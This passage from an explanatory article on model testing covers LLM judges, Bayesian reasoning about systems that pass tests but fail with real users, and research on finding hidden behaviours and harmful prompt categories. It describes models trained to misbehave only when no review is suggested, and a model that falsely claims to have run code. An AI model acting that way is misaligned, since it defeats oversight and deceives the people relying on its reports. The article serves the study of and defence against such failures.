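OpenAI also tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 was better at finding problems than two older models, o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. The judges also identified differences between model versions using only the text of conversations, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. This suggests that the method could help detect an unannounced update, although people already knew about these differences.

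Unlike the other measures, this one works only after people have used the model, so some of them may already have suffered harm.

### A system that recognises tests

Suppose a tester gives a 90% probability that the shop's model is sound and a 10% probability that it behaves perfectly in tests but fails 20% of the time with real customers. Under both hypotheses, every test should pass, so after 1,000 passes the probabilities are unchanged and the Bayesian surprise of every result has been zero. Twenty real conversations without a failure would lower the probability of the second hypothesis from 10% to about 0.1%.

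A tester who had not considered that the system might hide its failures would be worse off. Starting from a flat prior on a single failure rate, they would estimate that rate at about 1% after only 100 passes and become more confident with each further pass. The input scores don't help either, because the system can hide its failures on any prompt the tester chooses.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, suggested that nobody would review the answers. One of them, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they also trained a control that behaved well whether or not the prompt suggested this.

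The experiment used ten prompting attacks on all ten models. Five attacks put words at the start of the model's reply, and five asked the model to speak as a character other than an assistant. A judge examined 100 replies for each attack on each model, and found bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the faulty models and the controls.

Fine-tuning did separate the models that had the suspected behaviour from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, without the cue about missing review, and let only a small share of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) change. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than its control did. For four of the behaviours, the difference was clearest when about 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. The fifth, leaving tasks unfinished, needed 10% to 50%.

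The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, using training examples that were related but not identical to the implanted behaviours. The researchers chose those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the other AuditBench models could be harder to distinguish.

They then tested a fault that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much fabrication as full fine-tuning. The corresponding figure was zero for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An earlier automated search had found prompts that triggered the false claims about code, but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

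The comparison with a control resembles deviation from a prediction, but it scores a model and a suspected behaviour instead of a test input. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, which makes the method valuable for systems that recognise tests. However, the tester needs permission to fine-tune the model and a good guess about the behaviour. The cue in the experiment was an explicit statement, while a real system might infer from many small details that it was in a test. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

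### Prompts that no user would send

Nonsense is far from the training data, from passing inputs and from most earlier tests, so a tester who ranks inputs by distance may run a lot of it. Hong and colleagues, who rewarded novelty in red teaming, published a rambling prompt about a "Fun Zone" that breaks off mid-sentence. Their search also produced natural questions, such as how to find out whether a cat is a good friend.

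A bad answer to a nonsense input may matter if an attacker could use it. Otherwise, it is weak evidence of what customers will experience, and it is often unclear what a good answer would have been.

One solution is to search for kinds of prompt that people actually send. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a search for categories described in ordinary language, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. A single odd string will probably never occur again. But if a category accounts for one in a million prompts and half the answers are bad, a service that receives a billion prompts will give 500 bad answers a day.

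They collected 1.4 million public queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each, covering its subject, tone, style and format. They used these to train one model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic queries for a given category. They also trained a scoring model for each of 12 principles, such as not supporting illegal behaviour. A category's score is the average score of the answers to 16 of its queries.

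Rahn and colleagues compared two ways of searching:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the category writer to propose categories that draw bad answers. It leaves the query writer unchanged, so the queries stay natural.
- **Query-category iteration** keeps the five queries with the worst answers and asks a language model what they have in common. It then tries new queries that share all or some of those attributes, which helps to isolate the ones that matter.

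Each search could send 102,400 queries to the model under test. The baseline used the same budget on categories drawn at random. The table shows the score of the best category found, where higher means worse behaviour:

| Model and principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
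| GPT-4.1 mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

The scores have arbitrary units and are comparable only within the same principle. Both searches beat random choice in every setting, and query-category iteration usually found good categories with fewer queries. But these comparisons included prompts that openly asked for bad behaviour, so they don't show how efficiently the searches find failures on innocent prompts.

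For that purpose, the researchers added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked too openly for a violation. This brings the search closer to measuring deviation from a prediction, since a developer expects good answers to innocent questions. With the filter, they found that GPT-4.1 mini often recommended improvised blades and other contraband when asked for prison survival items. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging car accidents for insurance money when asked for business ideas in the grey (unofficial but legal) car market.

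Real users could encounter these failures, but the category for Claude Opus 4.1 also specified exactly ten ideas, a list format, short descriptions and a minimalist style. Each extra attribute makes matching prompts rarer, and the category's score doesn't reflect how often they occur. A developer would need to estimate their frequency from real traffic before deciding how urgent the problem is.

Rahn and colleagues require candidates to resemble real queries, while a tester who ranks by distance prefers candidates that differ from them. A tester can combine the two approaches by first restricting the pool to realistic prompts and then looking for variety within it.

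### Choosing and combining measures

The tester's access to the model limits which measures they can use. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can use novelty, predictions and Bayesian surprise, or take a *Clotho* ranking from an open model and check that it transfers. A tester who can read hidden states can also measure an input's distance from inputs the model has passed. Distance from the training data is worth considering only if the tester also has the relevant data. A tester who is allowed to fine-tune the model can check for a suspected behaviour without knowing its trigger.

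The choice also depends on which step takes the most resources. If that step is human judgement, the tester can run a large pool of inputs and have people read only the answers that deviate most from a prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly used surprise late in the process, when they had a language model rank the behaviours they had found by how surprising or dangerous they were. Such rankings may be unreliable, because the language model in AutoDiscovery gave surprise ratings that matched human surprise poorly.

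A tester who wants many examples of a known failure should look near earlier failures. Novelty is better for finding new failure modes, as long as the measured distances between inputs reflect differences that matter. Repeating old prompts is better for monitoring model updates. Expected information gain suits a tester who wants to learn about failure rates and has a credible list of hypotheses.

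Using several measures is sensible because each can miss failures that another finds, but averaging their ranks can hide a failure that only one measure ranks highly. Suppose a failing prompt ranks first of 1,000 for novelty and 900th for distance from passing inputs. Its average rank is 450.5, which puts it behind a prompt that ranks 200th on both. A tester who can run 100 tests would probably miss the failing prompt by averaging, but would run it first by alternating between the two lists, starting with novelty.

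Fixed shares of the budget have the same advantage. A tester at the shop with 500 tests and no access to hidden states might divide them like this (the proportions are only an illustration):

| Tests | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Old prompts with known good answers | Detect changes in the model |
| 150 | Realistic prompts far from all earlier tests | Find new failure modes |
| 150 | 30 prompts similar to known failures, five runs each | Find intermittent failures |
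| 100 | Prompts drawn at random from recent customer messages | Estimate the failure rate |

The random share will usually contain few failures, but it is the only part that doesn't depend on a score being right. If all 100 random prompts pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such messages is below about 3%, provided that the checks recognise every kind of failure and the model doesn't behave better because it is being tested. Either assumption could be wrong, so the tester also has to read some complete answers and examine conversations with real customers.
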